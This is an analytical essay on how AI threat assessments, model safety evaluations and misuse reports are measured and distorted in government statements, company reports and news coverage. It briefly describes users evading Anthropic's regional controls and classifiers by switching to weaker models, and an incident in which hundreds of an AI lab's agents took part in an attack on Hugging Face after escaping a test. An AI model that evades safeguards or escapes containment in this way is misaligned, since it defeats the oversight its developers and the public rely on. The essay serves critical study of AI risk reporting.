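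The NCSC's second forecast is one of the analyses from 2025 or earlier that the centre called out of date after Zero Energy, and the centre was sensible to admit this. Anyone who still cites the forecast's 2025 probabilities because its title covers the period to 2027 is going against the NCSC's own advice.

The most advanced operations may not stay limited to rich states either. In an article on a 2026 warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that such operations are likely to stay with states that have the money, data and expertise to adapt models or build their own. But the low cost of the Zero Energy runs suggests that money is less of an obstacle, so who can run such operations depends heavily on who can get a capable model without safeguards.

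### When governments test models

A government test produces a count, such as 12 successes in 12 runs, rather than a word such as "likely". The count helps with only one step of a threat assessment, because analysts must still judge who would want to carry out the attack, whether they could get the model, and whether the target would stop them.

This matters particularly for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose two hostile groups use a restricted model that succeeds in 90% of attacks, and forty use an open-weight model that succeeds in 30%. If each group attacks once, the restricted model will produce 1.8 successful attacks on average, and the open-weight model 12. A minister who compared only the test scores would wrongly conclude that the open-weight model posed less of a threat.

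Tests of attacks also leave out the effect on defenders, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint article with the NCSC on how defenders can use the same advances in AI to harden their systems and detect threats.

Tests of a rival country's models are especially easy to exaggerate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, is part of the Department of Commerce. The department has an interest in the success of American companies, so a sceptic could fairly ask whether it would publish a comparison that American models lost. But if the centre describes its methods well enough, other laboratories can download an open-weight Chinese model and repeat the tests, which makes tests of these models easier to check than Zero Energy.

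The choice of test conditions can make an accurate comparison favour one side. Suppose an American service complies with 10% of harmful requests when its classifiers are on and 50% when they are off. A Chinese open-weight model, which users run on their own computers without classifiers, complies with 60%. The government could truthfully report that the Chinese model complies with six times as many harmful requests as the American service, or with only a fifth more than the American model without its classifiers. The first comparison is more useful to a company choosing a product, and the second to someone who wants to know how the developers trained their models.

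"Chinese AI is unsafe" goes well beyond either result because it covers every Chinese model and every kind of risk. It also leaves out the American model's 50%. AISI was more careful in July 2026, when it published a comparison involving open-weight models and limited its conclusion to cyber tasks. That result can't support a claim about help with biological weapons or about AI in general.

Officials sometimes act on a threat without publishing any measurement that would let outsiders judge it. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như “vũ khí hạt nhân”*, which draws on AFP and Reuters, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic stop giving foreign nationals access to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary allowed a small group of American cybersecurity companies to use Mythos 5 and said that Anthropic had worked with the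 government on the threats connected with the models. By 30 June, the Commerce Department had lifted its export controls on both models.

The controls lasted 18 days. An outsider who knew only the decisions couldn't tell whether Anthropic had fixed a serious problem, officials had overestimated the danger at first, or the political pressure had changed. Each explanation would lead to a different conclusion about the models. The government could have made the correct explanation much clearer by publishing test results from before and after the changes.

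On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons at a technology conference in Washington. AFP interpreted the speech as support for the administration's tough stance on releasing advanced models. Ratcliffe had testified beside Gabbard in March, when the agencies' written assessment contained nothing as dramatic. He may have learned something alarming since then, but his comparison isn't equivalent to an intelligence assessment because it came with no statement of likelihood or confidence.

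### Secrecy, politics and internal safeguards

If intelligence agencies hide a weak source, the public may mistake a guess for a firm finding, much as readers of the 2002 estimate on Iraq could not tell what its confidence levels meant. Hiding a strong source may instead make the public version seem vaguer than the evidence justifies. The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, so details missing from the public assessment may well be in the classified one.

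Politics can affect which threats the agencies discuss, and in what order, without anyone changing a judgement. Gabbard told senators that the assessment followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy. The agencies also write that border enforcement has succeeded "due to President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border", which reads more like a campaign speech than intelligence analysis. This makes it harder to assume the document is independent, though it doesn't show that anyone altered the AI section.

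Disinformation is a more relevant case. In the 2024 edition, the agencies judged that governments were "likely" to exploit new technologies, including generative AI, to repress people abroad. The 2025 edition mentioned Russian deepfakes. According to Defense One, disinformation was absent from both the 2026 edition and the Senate hearing, after the administration and its party had spent two years dismantling efforts against misinformation.

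People who work in the field still think disinformation is a serious problem. *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), collected responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Respondents ranked misuse of AI by adversaries as the top threat to US national security (72% put it in their top three) and automated disinformation as the second. The survey measures opinion rather than the amount of disinformation, so it can't prove that the agencies were wrong to leave the subject out, but it makes it less plausible that they did so because experts had stopped worrying.

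The US directive has rules against this kind of distortion. Analysts must not shape their judgements to suit a policy, and they should consider other explanations and explain how their judgements have changed since earlier publications. An assessment that followed the last rule closely would have explained why it no longer covered disinformation, even if the reason was only a lack of space. Analysts also should not avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong, which is a good reason to give a likelihood for at least some of the claims about AI.

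ODNI checks samples of the agencies' work against these standards and prepares its findings for Congress. Analysts who suspect political interference can complain to an *Analytic Ombuds*, a senior official who may start an inquiry. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first, but they can go directly to the Ombuds if they think those procedures won't keep their complaint confidential.

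These safeguards probably protect better against poorly supported statements than against pressure from senior officials. The Ombuds operates independently and holds no other post in ODNI, but reports to one of its deputy directors and advises the Director, whom the president appoints. Confidentiality protects analysts from reprisals, but it means the public may never learn whether anyone complained about the AI section or what an inquiry found.

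## What happens to a finding in headlines and citations

An editor has about a dozen words for a headline and, unlike an intelligence analyst, no official scale for expressing doubt, so a qualification can easily disappear. The biology section of Anthropic's September 2026 report is a good test case because Anthropic qualified it clearly and news outlets began covering it the same day.

### Five cases from biology

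All five cases involve working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries. (*Gain-of-function* research, in the first row, alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property.)

| Type of research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function research on a virus | Edited later research documents, and wrote code for the platform that gave the scientists access | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
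| Bird flu in mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Poxviruses | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms, with drugs as the stated goal | Helped with data and software | Mostly did not intervene |
| Toxins, mostly presented as drug research | Helped with computer-based design and progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

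Anthropic did not claim that these scientists intended harm. It judged that its models gave the bird flu researcher limited help, most of it clerical. It did not treat the cases as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science but some with notable dual-use potential.

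Anthropic claimed that state actors of concern are linked to significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls to use Claude. It has good evidence of the evasion, but that is weak evidence of the scientists' aims, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries and even a historian there would have to evade the controls to use it.

Some clues are more specific. The scientists planned the gain-of-function work for a military institute, though such institutes also develop vaccines and other defences. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep some descriptions vague in progress reports, but researchers often have ordinary reasons to hide unpublished work. Anthropic attributed the bans in the venom and toxin cases to use from an unsupported region, not to weapons work.

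### What the news reports changed

Anthropic's central claim was that scientists had used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* includes this phrase in its summary, and the headline includes the word "possible". But the word "for" in the headline implies that the scientists had a purpose Anthropic did not assert.

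The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* goes much further. According to its first sentence, researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons", with no "could" or "possible". This accuses people of a grave crime when Anthropic had described them only as working scientists. Readers without a subscription see only the headline and two sentences, so they would miss any correction later in the article.

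The text of *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026), an article on the technology site HotHardware, is more careful than its title and gives readers reason to doubt it. The article explains that legitimate vaccine work may use the same methods as work on harmful pathogens. It also cites Anthropic's Jacob Klein on how rarely anyone explicitly asks a model to build a bioweapon.

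Scripps News ran a CNN story that kept "could support" in its first sentence but lost or altered most of the other qualifications:

| Anthropic's qualification | Scripps News | Leong |
|---|---|---|
| The work *could* support weapons development | Kept | Lost in the title, mostly kept in the text |
| Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm | Changed to Anthropic being unable to be certain | Replaced by a general remark that intent is hard to identify |
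| The cases are not evidence of an imminent threat | Missing | Missing |
| Most of the 35 research efforts were ordinary civilian science | Changed to 35 efforts with "potentially concerning activity" | Missing, along with the number |
| The help with bird flu research was limited | Missing | Missing |

The change to the 35 research efforts is the most serious factual error in the Scripps story. "Most" of 35 means at least 18, so at most 17 could have been concerning, and Anthropic's word "some" suggests fewer. The story also omits that Anthropic searched only activity linked to certain state institutions. Readers could easily think that a month of ordinary Claude use had turned up 35 suspicious biology projects.

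The story then quotes Anthropic's line that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The line comes from the report's section on hacking, but the story places it between two paragraphs about biology, where it suggests that amateurs can now make biological weapons. An attentive reader could notice the problem, because the next sentence of the quotation mentions cybersecurity. The five cases involve trained scientists, some with access to specialised laboratories, so they are not evidence about amateurs.

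Some changes made Anthropic's defences look better than they were. Leong wrote that Anthropic's latest models reject dual-use biological queries "entirely", but Anthropic had written that they restrict a wide range of them. Leong also wrote that Anthropic intentionally limited suspicious accounts to older models. According to Anthropic, its classifiers blocked the bird flu work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. "Disrupted" and "blocked" also overstate Anthropic's success when applied to all five cases. Anthropic banned the accounts, but in three of the cases its classifiers had let most or all of the work through.

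Lack of time or space doesn't fully explain these losses. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) quoted the statement about imminence in their Axios article, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, the morning after Anthropic published, and they called the cases "potential instances". The article still opens with warnings about AI destroying humanity. It also cites the IST survey for the finding that 70% of experts think AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. That figure includes experts who only expect the risk to rise, so citing it as a measure of the present danger would be a mistake.

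### How Anthropic's presentation contributed

Some of this came from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic says in the introduction that its case studies come from operations in which "threat actors tried to use Claude for malicious activity". That description covers the biology cases too, and it conflicts with the later statement that Anthropic does not assert any intent to harm. Anthropic also calls the activity "misuse" in the title of the biology section. A reporter who relied on the introduction could reasonably conclude that the scientists were malicious.

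The report's order made things worse. The biology section comes straight after the section on conventional weapons, which covers rockets, torpedo defences and attack drones. The biology section opens with the potentially catastrophic consequences of biological misuse. The statement about intent comes at the end of a paragraph about why Anthropic withheld names, and the statements about imminence and civilian science don't appear until the conclusions, after all five cases. The report is 154 pages long, according to the Washington Examiner, and many reporters were presumably on deadline.

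Anthropic also said that, to its knowledge, it was the first private company to publicly share evidence of the potential misuse of its platform for developing biological weapons. This claim is fairly narrow, but it gave editors a reason to treat the section as the main news. The Washington Examiner described it as the industry's "first known admission" that the development of biological weapons overlaps with AI misuse. The newspaper changed "to our knowledge" to "known", dropped "potential", and presented a company's disclosure about its users as a confession.

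Anthropic weakens its own caveat when it writes that sophisticated actors can hide their intent behind plausible research, and that it is reporting interactions of this kind. Concealment is a real problem, but this reasoning can make innocent behaviour look suspicious. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 scientists in a field secretly works on weapons, and that these scientists would send Claude the same messages as honest ones. After reading a scientist's messages, an investigator should still put the probability that the scientist works on weapons at 1 in 1,000. That probability should rise only if the investigator finds something that weapons developers do more often than other scientists.

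Anthropic's historical example is Biopreparat, a Soviet programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a good reason to investigate institutions as well as individuals. The headlines about scientists also look less fair, because on this theory the scientists might know nothing about a weapon.

Anthropic could have prevented much of the confusion by saying at the top of the section that the work described was dual-use research by working scientists and that Anthropic did not know the purpose of the research. It could also have published the section separately from the cases about criminals and spies. Fewer people might have read it, but the coverage would probably have been more accurate.

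### Four tactics in warnings about AI

Sean Lawson, who has studied how people talk about threats in the American cybersecurity debate, names several of these distortions in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (2026). His main example is a 22 October post by Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had earlier called the Mythos announcement overblown. Marcus reported that AI agents were hitting US banks and warned that other infrastructure might be next.

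*Conflation* means combining different threats into one. Marcus's post covered AI agents in bank accounts, attacks in Japan, a Latin American "Cybercartel", deepfakes, disinformation and the effects of AI on education. Lawson argues that this makes the threat seem larger but harder to respond to, since a measure that protects a bank won't help a school. The Scripps story similarly moved a claim about hackers into an article about biology.

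*Strategic ambiguity* is vagueness that lets people conclude what they were already inclined to believe. A writer can describe the consequences vaguely, with words such as "mayhem", or describe a definite event and leave its cause vague. Marcus left the cause vague when he wrote that AI agents "may have" facilitated an October attack on refrigeration systems in France. The sentence wasn't provably false, but the Wikipedia page Marcus linked to did not mention AI agents, according to Lawson.

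*Appropriation* means using the fear caused by one kind of event to warn about another. In Lawson's earlier work, writers warning about cyberattacks usually cited disasters that had nothing to do with computers. In the French case, writers warning about AI cited a real cyberattack. In the extreme form, which Lawson calls turning fact into fiction, writers claim without evidence that the feared technology caused the event.

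*Determinism* means presenting a possible future as certain. Lawson's example is an Associated Press story in which Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor, said people should "absolutely expect" more such attacks because of AI.

Lawson's categories are useful for spotting weak arguments, but they don't show whether a warning is true. Chandrasekaran may be right about the trend, and a confident forecast isn't necessarily a trick. The word "strategic" also implies that the writer chose to be vague, but Lawson's only evidence is the wording, and Marcus may have been careless. A fair use of the list is to find claims that need evidence and then look for it.

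### Who hacked the refrigerators?

The French attack hit about 700 supermarket sites on the night of 11–12 October 2026, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026). The attackers changed the defrosting settings on refrigeration controllers. They also turned off the temperature alarms, and the equipment heated up to 50°C, as Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026) reports. Food worth tens of millions of euros spoiled and at least 15 fires broke out.

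Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* reports that the attack hit about 700 "food distribution centers". This looks like a mistranslation, because French sources describe sites of the *grande distribution*, which means large retail chains. An English reader could picture 700 warehouses, and an attack on those would threaten the food supply much more than an attack on 700 shops.

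The speculation about AI also changed as it spread. The Associated Press wrote that it was unclear whether the attack "involved" AI, and reported Chandrasekaran's suggestion that an AI lab's experiment might have caused it, as had happened when OpenAI breached an Australian health department website. Rediff News' *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets* repeats the suggestion but changes the open question to whether AI was "responsible". "Responsible" implies much more than "involved", because an attacker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a script has involved AI without making it responsible for the attack.

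Better evidence was available at the time. UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets* relays Politico's report that the attackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices that didn't need to be online. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security company Synacktiv, told Anadolu that a 15-year-old could have done it. Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* reports that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, had ruled out a sophisticated attack. The agency's head told the Senate about weak passwords and equipment directly exposed to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *Piratage des frigos en supermarchés*.

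On 9 November, France blamed a cyberattack on supermarkets' refrigerated shelves on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *La France accuse l'Iran d'une cyberattaque contre les rayons réfrigérés des supermarchés* quotes the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, stating the attribution without hedging. The published clues include traces of Farsi, IP addresses leading to devices in Iran, claims of responsibility on an online channel from 13 October, and servers that the attackers had also used to look for other industrial equipment. Clubic rightly cautions that attackers can disguise an IP address and that opening a judicial investigation is not a conviction. But several kinds of clues together are more convincing than an IP address alone.

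If France is right, an AI lab's experiment did not cause the attack, though the Iranian unit may still have used AI. None of the clues reported from the French investigation involves AI, but this is only weak evidence that the unit didn't use it, because investigators chose those clues to identify the attacker, not to list every tool. More importantly, the attack was simple. Attackers who could find exposed controllers and guess weak passwords had little need for AI, so any help from AI was probably small.

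AI could still play a part in the next attack. UA.News reports that the security company Claroty reproduced the first flaws in some of the Danish-made equipment in 28 minutes for $6, apparently with an AI model. This is evidence of what AI can do, but it doesn't show that the October attackers used it. Claroty sells protection for such equipment, so it benefits from the attention.

The attack was simple, but France accused part of a foreign military of carrying it out. Someone who read only Tellier's remark might have expected an amateur. In early November, further attacks hit more than a hundred European sites, including some with refrigeration equipment used by French blood banks. KultureGeek notes that nobody had established a definite link between these and the October attack, so counting them as Iranian would be another case of conflation.

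### Three errors that outsiders corrected

In 2025, researchers at MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security claimed in a working paper that about 80% of the ransomware attacks they studied used AI. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the GTG-1002 report, objected that the paper listed almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence. MIT then removed the paper from its website.

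Labelling groups instead of attacks as "AI-using" can greatly inflate the reported share of attacks that involve AI. Suppose ten gangs each carry out 100 attacks, and eight of the gangs use AI in one attack each. Anyone who counts every attack by an "AI-using" gang will report that 80% of attacks involve AI, although the true share is 0.8%. A reader who sees such a figure should check what the authors counted.

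The security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET cautioned that the program looked like a prototype and that the company hadn't seen it in a real attack. Headlines presented it less cautiously, as a new criminal weapon. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built the program for an academic project and uploaded it to a malware-scanning service during testing, and ESET updated its announcement.

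This correction meant that PromptLock was not an example of criminals using AI ransomware. Concluding that AI ransomware is a myth would still have been a mistake, because the researchers had shown that a language model could generate the code for parts of a ransomware attack.

German researchers found that some references in threat reports from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, led to web pages that didn't exist. The agency acknowledged the errors and said that staff had used AI for minor editing. A claim with a false reference may still be true, but readers can no longer check it. Another author may also trust an EU agency enough to copy both the claim and the reference.

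Outsiders could correct these errors because the claims were checkable. Security researchers knew the ransomware gangs, the people who wrote PromptLock recognised their own program, and anyone could click on ENISA's links. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for its biology cases. The scientists can't easily reply to an accusation that doesn't name them, and other biologists can't judge research that Anthropic has described only in outline. Anthropic had good reasons to withhold these details, but withholding them makes a later correction much less likely, so the original wording matters more.

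### Dismissing a real finding as hype

Conflation can also make a real event look trivial. The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Other AIs* mocks the attack on Hugging Face together with AI's skill at mathematics and predictions that AI will kill everyone, then calls the moment "another cycle of hype and mania". A forecast of extinction is open to dispute, but METR's investigators confirmed that the attack happened and that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part.

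The writer doesn't deny the attack. The writer mainly objects that talk about what machines might decide distracts people from what their makers are doing now. That concern is reasonable, and the Hugging Face attack supports it better than it supports the charge of hype, because a company failed to contain its own test. A reader who dismissed the incident would miss one of the best recent examples of why developers need to be accountable.

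Bruce Schneier's dismissal of Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer case. He turned AISLE's limited result for small models into a claim that many of them were just as capable, although Semgrep's closer comparison suggested otherwise. His title, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, could mislead people further, because someone who saw only the title would probably conclude that companies didn't need to hurry with repairs.

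## Standards for reporting tests and threat cases

Readers could tell that Schneier had overstated AISLE's result because Fort had disclosed that the small models received only short sections of code. Many reports omit details like this. Researchers, companies and governments have begun to write standards for what reports should contain, and they have made more progress with tests than with threat cases.

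### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025, both for developers who write model reports and for outsiders who judge them. It covers chemical and biological *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a reader should be able to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, and what a typical question looks like |
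| Construction and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | How many runs there were, and how uncertain the score is |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
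| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed with it |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only if people marked the answers and others only if a model did. A report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. For example, if a developer used 50 questions from a longer test, its report gets half a point for stating that number. To get the full point, the report must also give the length of the original test and explain how the developer chose the 50.

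McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also had five people use a near-final version of the checklist to score two real model reports, then clarified its wording. Consulting the companies probably made the checklist more practical, but it also gave them a say in how strictly outsiders would judge them.

To address the problem behind "cannot rule out", developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Suppose novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert help in a real laboratory, because the test is much easier than the real work. For the same reason, a score above 60% is only weak evidence that it can, and the developer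 should tell readers this.

STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could run a useless test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later scheme that collects published evaluation results and scores how completely developers have documented them, also leaves open whether a result is good enough for safety or regulation.

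### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) uses STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the researchers behind STREAM wrote it. Two of them usually scored each test separately, then all three settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object. The reports they scored were among the most detailed of that spring. The developers had written them before STREAM existed, so a low score doesn't mean that anyone ignored the standard.

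| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | A detail included | A detail omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | How OpenAI had changed a test on laboratory protocols | Labelled confidence intervals for a virology test |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Human scores on the virology test | An example from a private 33-question test on biological weapons |
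| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | Human scores on the virology test |

The researchers thought OpenAI had explained the change to the protocol test very clearly, so its explanation is a better example of good practice than of the poor documentation McCaslin and colleagues had complained about.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in one report or another, far more than any single report met for a typical test, so the developers could improve a lot by copying each other. The other seven were not met in any report. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or a description of the evidence that would have led to a different conclusion.

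Some omissions could change what a reader concludes. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators had both models pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The creators recommended this harder version only after the o3 report came out, but OpenAI could have warned that the easier version might hide differences between strong models.

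Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added human expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is much more informative than Google's, but it is unfair to the experts on the virology test because they took a harder version than Gemini did. The researchers disclosed this in a caption, where many readers will miss it.

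Developers have since fixed at least one of the gaps. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra gives indicative thresholds for its tests of laboratory knowledge. Scores are still hard to compare between companies. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a table of programming test scores in which only the figures for two Anthropic models are comparable, because companies ran the test differently. Such a table can meet many documentation criteria and still mislead readers who compare the scores.

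### Deciding what to publish

A report detailed enough for outsiders to repeat a weapons test might also help someone build the weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what the member companies of this industry body think developers should disclose, and to whom:

| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, who took part, main findings, limitations |
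| 2 | Trusted experts, governments and other developers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods, how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific ways to exploit the model, training data, private question sets |

The tier can depend on the result. Developers would normally name the model they tested, but not if the test revealed a serious weakness that attackers could exploit. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous capability, since there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer may publish only the overall level of risk.

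Withholding details of the most alarming findings makes sense for security, but readers will often have the least evidence for these findings, which are also the easiest to inflate. Withholding details may also fail to keep the result secret. If a company publishes full results for nine models and only a risk level for the tenth, people can guess what it found.

Many of the experts wanted developers to tell the public how they had enhanced a model for testing, for example by giving it extra tools. The Frontier Model Forum put this in Tier 2 because there was no consensus, but suggested that developers could at least publish the number of hours they spent on enhancement. That would help readers judge a claim that a model can't do something, because a failure after two hours of effort is much weaker evidence than one after 500.

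The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives broader advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department, ISED. It asks evaluators to be as open as possible by default and to disclose a test's purpose, method and limitations, the exact model and settings, and any conflicts of interest. STREAM has no criterion for conflicts of interest.

The institute also wants confidence intervals with almost every result. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval is about 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. If both models took the same test, evaluators could learn more by comparing their answers question by question, which removes the effect of differences in question difficulty.

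The institute wants evaluators to withhold dangerous material, methods of getting around safeguards, and much of the test itself. Withholding the test protects its accuracy and has nothing to do with weapons. Once questions are public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and the scores stop measuring ability on new problems. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some questions private. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 60% on private ones of equal difficulty, it was probably trained on the public ones.

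Openness conflicts with safety over only some details, such as the name of a pathogen or the steps of a protocol, which could help an attacker. The 2025 reports omit details that would be of little use to an attacker, including the number of runs, the margin of error and the scores of human experts. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that publishing human scores is unlikely to increase the risk.

### Making a redaction accountable

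McCaslin and colleagues don't penalise a developer for omitting dangerous details if the developer states that it gave them to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and that body provides a statement about them. They also show how to redact an example question by removing the virus and the laboratory steps but leaving notes such as "4 redacted protocol steps" and the approximate number of words, so readers can still see how complex the task is.

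A developer could combine these ideas in a short note:

> We removed the name of a virus and four laboratory steps (about 600 words) because they could help someone make the virus more dangerous. The national AI safety institute read the full text and confirms that the removed material matches this description and does not weaken our conclusion. We will review the redaction within 12 months.

The wording of the outside body's statement matters. "We received the full report" means only that the body has a copy. "We read the full report and the redactions do not affect its conclusion" is much more useful. "We agree with the conclusion" is a further claim, and the body may have to run its own tests to support it. METR's investigators made the second kind of statement about OpenAI's redactions to their report on the Hugging Face attack. Such a statement is reliable only to the extent that the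 people making it are free to say something unwelcome.

The review date prevents temporary secrecy from becoming permanent. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing information about a model's weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set time such as 12 months.

A developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full text so that it can later prove it didn't change the hidden part, as Anthropic did for flaws found by Mythos Preview. Hashing only a single word, such as a virus's name, would be unsafe because someone could hash the names of all known viruses and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and reveal the string when it reveals the text.

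### What outsiders can check in a threat report

No equivalent of STREAM exists for threat reports, but investigators already use several conventions that help with part of the problem:

| Convention | What it lets a reader check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Whether the same file, server, website or account appears elsewhere | Who was behind it, and whether AI helped |
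| MITRE ATT&CK | Whether two reports describe the same technique, and whether a defender can detect it | Whether the technique worked, and how much AI contributed |
| Confidence levels | Which claims the investigators think are weakest | Whether their confidence is justified |

OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how much indicators can add. One user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The status report named a hashtag the campaign had launched. OpenAI's investigators found that hashtag on several platforms from late October 2025, mostly in posts that almost nobody had seen. Other people could also search for the hashtag and confirm that the posts existed and were unpopular, but not that the user had written about them in ChatGPT or worked with the police.

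This evidence also goes out of date. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Investigators who want others to be able to check their work should therefore save public copies of the posts as well as listing the accounts.

MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue Guru and colleagues used in their study of banned accounts, gives each attack technique a name and number. Phishing is T1566, so a defender can look it up without guessing what an author means by "social engineering". In June 2025, OpenAI published a table on a fraudulent job-application scheme that used a version of the catalogue for language models to match activities, such as automatically writing fake résumés, to standard categories. Such tables help readers compare cases, but they can make thin evidence look rigorous, because an investigator can assign a number to something a user only asked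 about. They should therefore also show whether the user requested, received or used each piece of help.

Confidence levels work best when investigators give one for each claim. OpenAI came close to this in June 2026. It judged that one group of accounts "likely" originated in China and was "likely" supporting activity aligned with the Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. In August, OpenAI wrote that another group "very likely" originated in Russia. Neither report defines "likely" or "very likely". If OpenAI adopted a published scale like those intelligence agencies use, readers could eventually check how often its "likely" judgements were right.

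### The Breakout Scale

Influence operations have a standard of their own. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts them into six categories by how far their content spreads from the place where the operators first posted it:

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, within the original community | Two Chinese-origin campaigns about US technology (OpenAI, June 2026) |
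| 2 | New communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | A pro-Chinese spam network known as Spamouflage Dragon (Nimmo) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar (OpenAI, February 2026) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "No Bell", pro-Russian articles on African news sites (OpenAI, February 2026) |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians | The Russian campaign in Latin America (OpenAI, October 2026) |
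| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 hack of the US Democratic National Committee (Nimmo) |

Nimmo designed the scale because outsiders can rarely measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, but can often see who repeated its content. He hoped that consistent ratings would reduce the danger of "panic or complacency". Raw totals often cause panic. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen Facebook posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, but that figure doesn't measure how many people noticed or believed the posts.

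Publication on a small news site can put an operation in a higher category than one that reached far more people. The Rybar network behind Fish Food had about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, and one post written with ChatGPT got over 150,000 views. OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category 3 because it found no mainstream coverage. No Bell had one Facebook page with about 3,000 followers and others with almost none, but OpenAI put it at the low end of Category 4 because news sites had published its articles.

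A Category 6 rating is meant for setting priorities, so it is a poor measure of harm afterwards and also doesn't prove that an operation succeeded. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still puts the operation in Category 6, because an investigator who had found it beforehand would have needed to act urgently.

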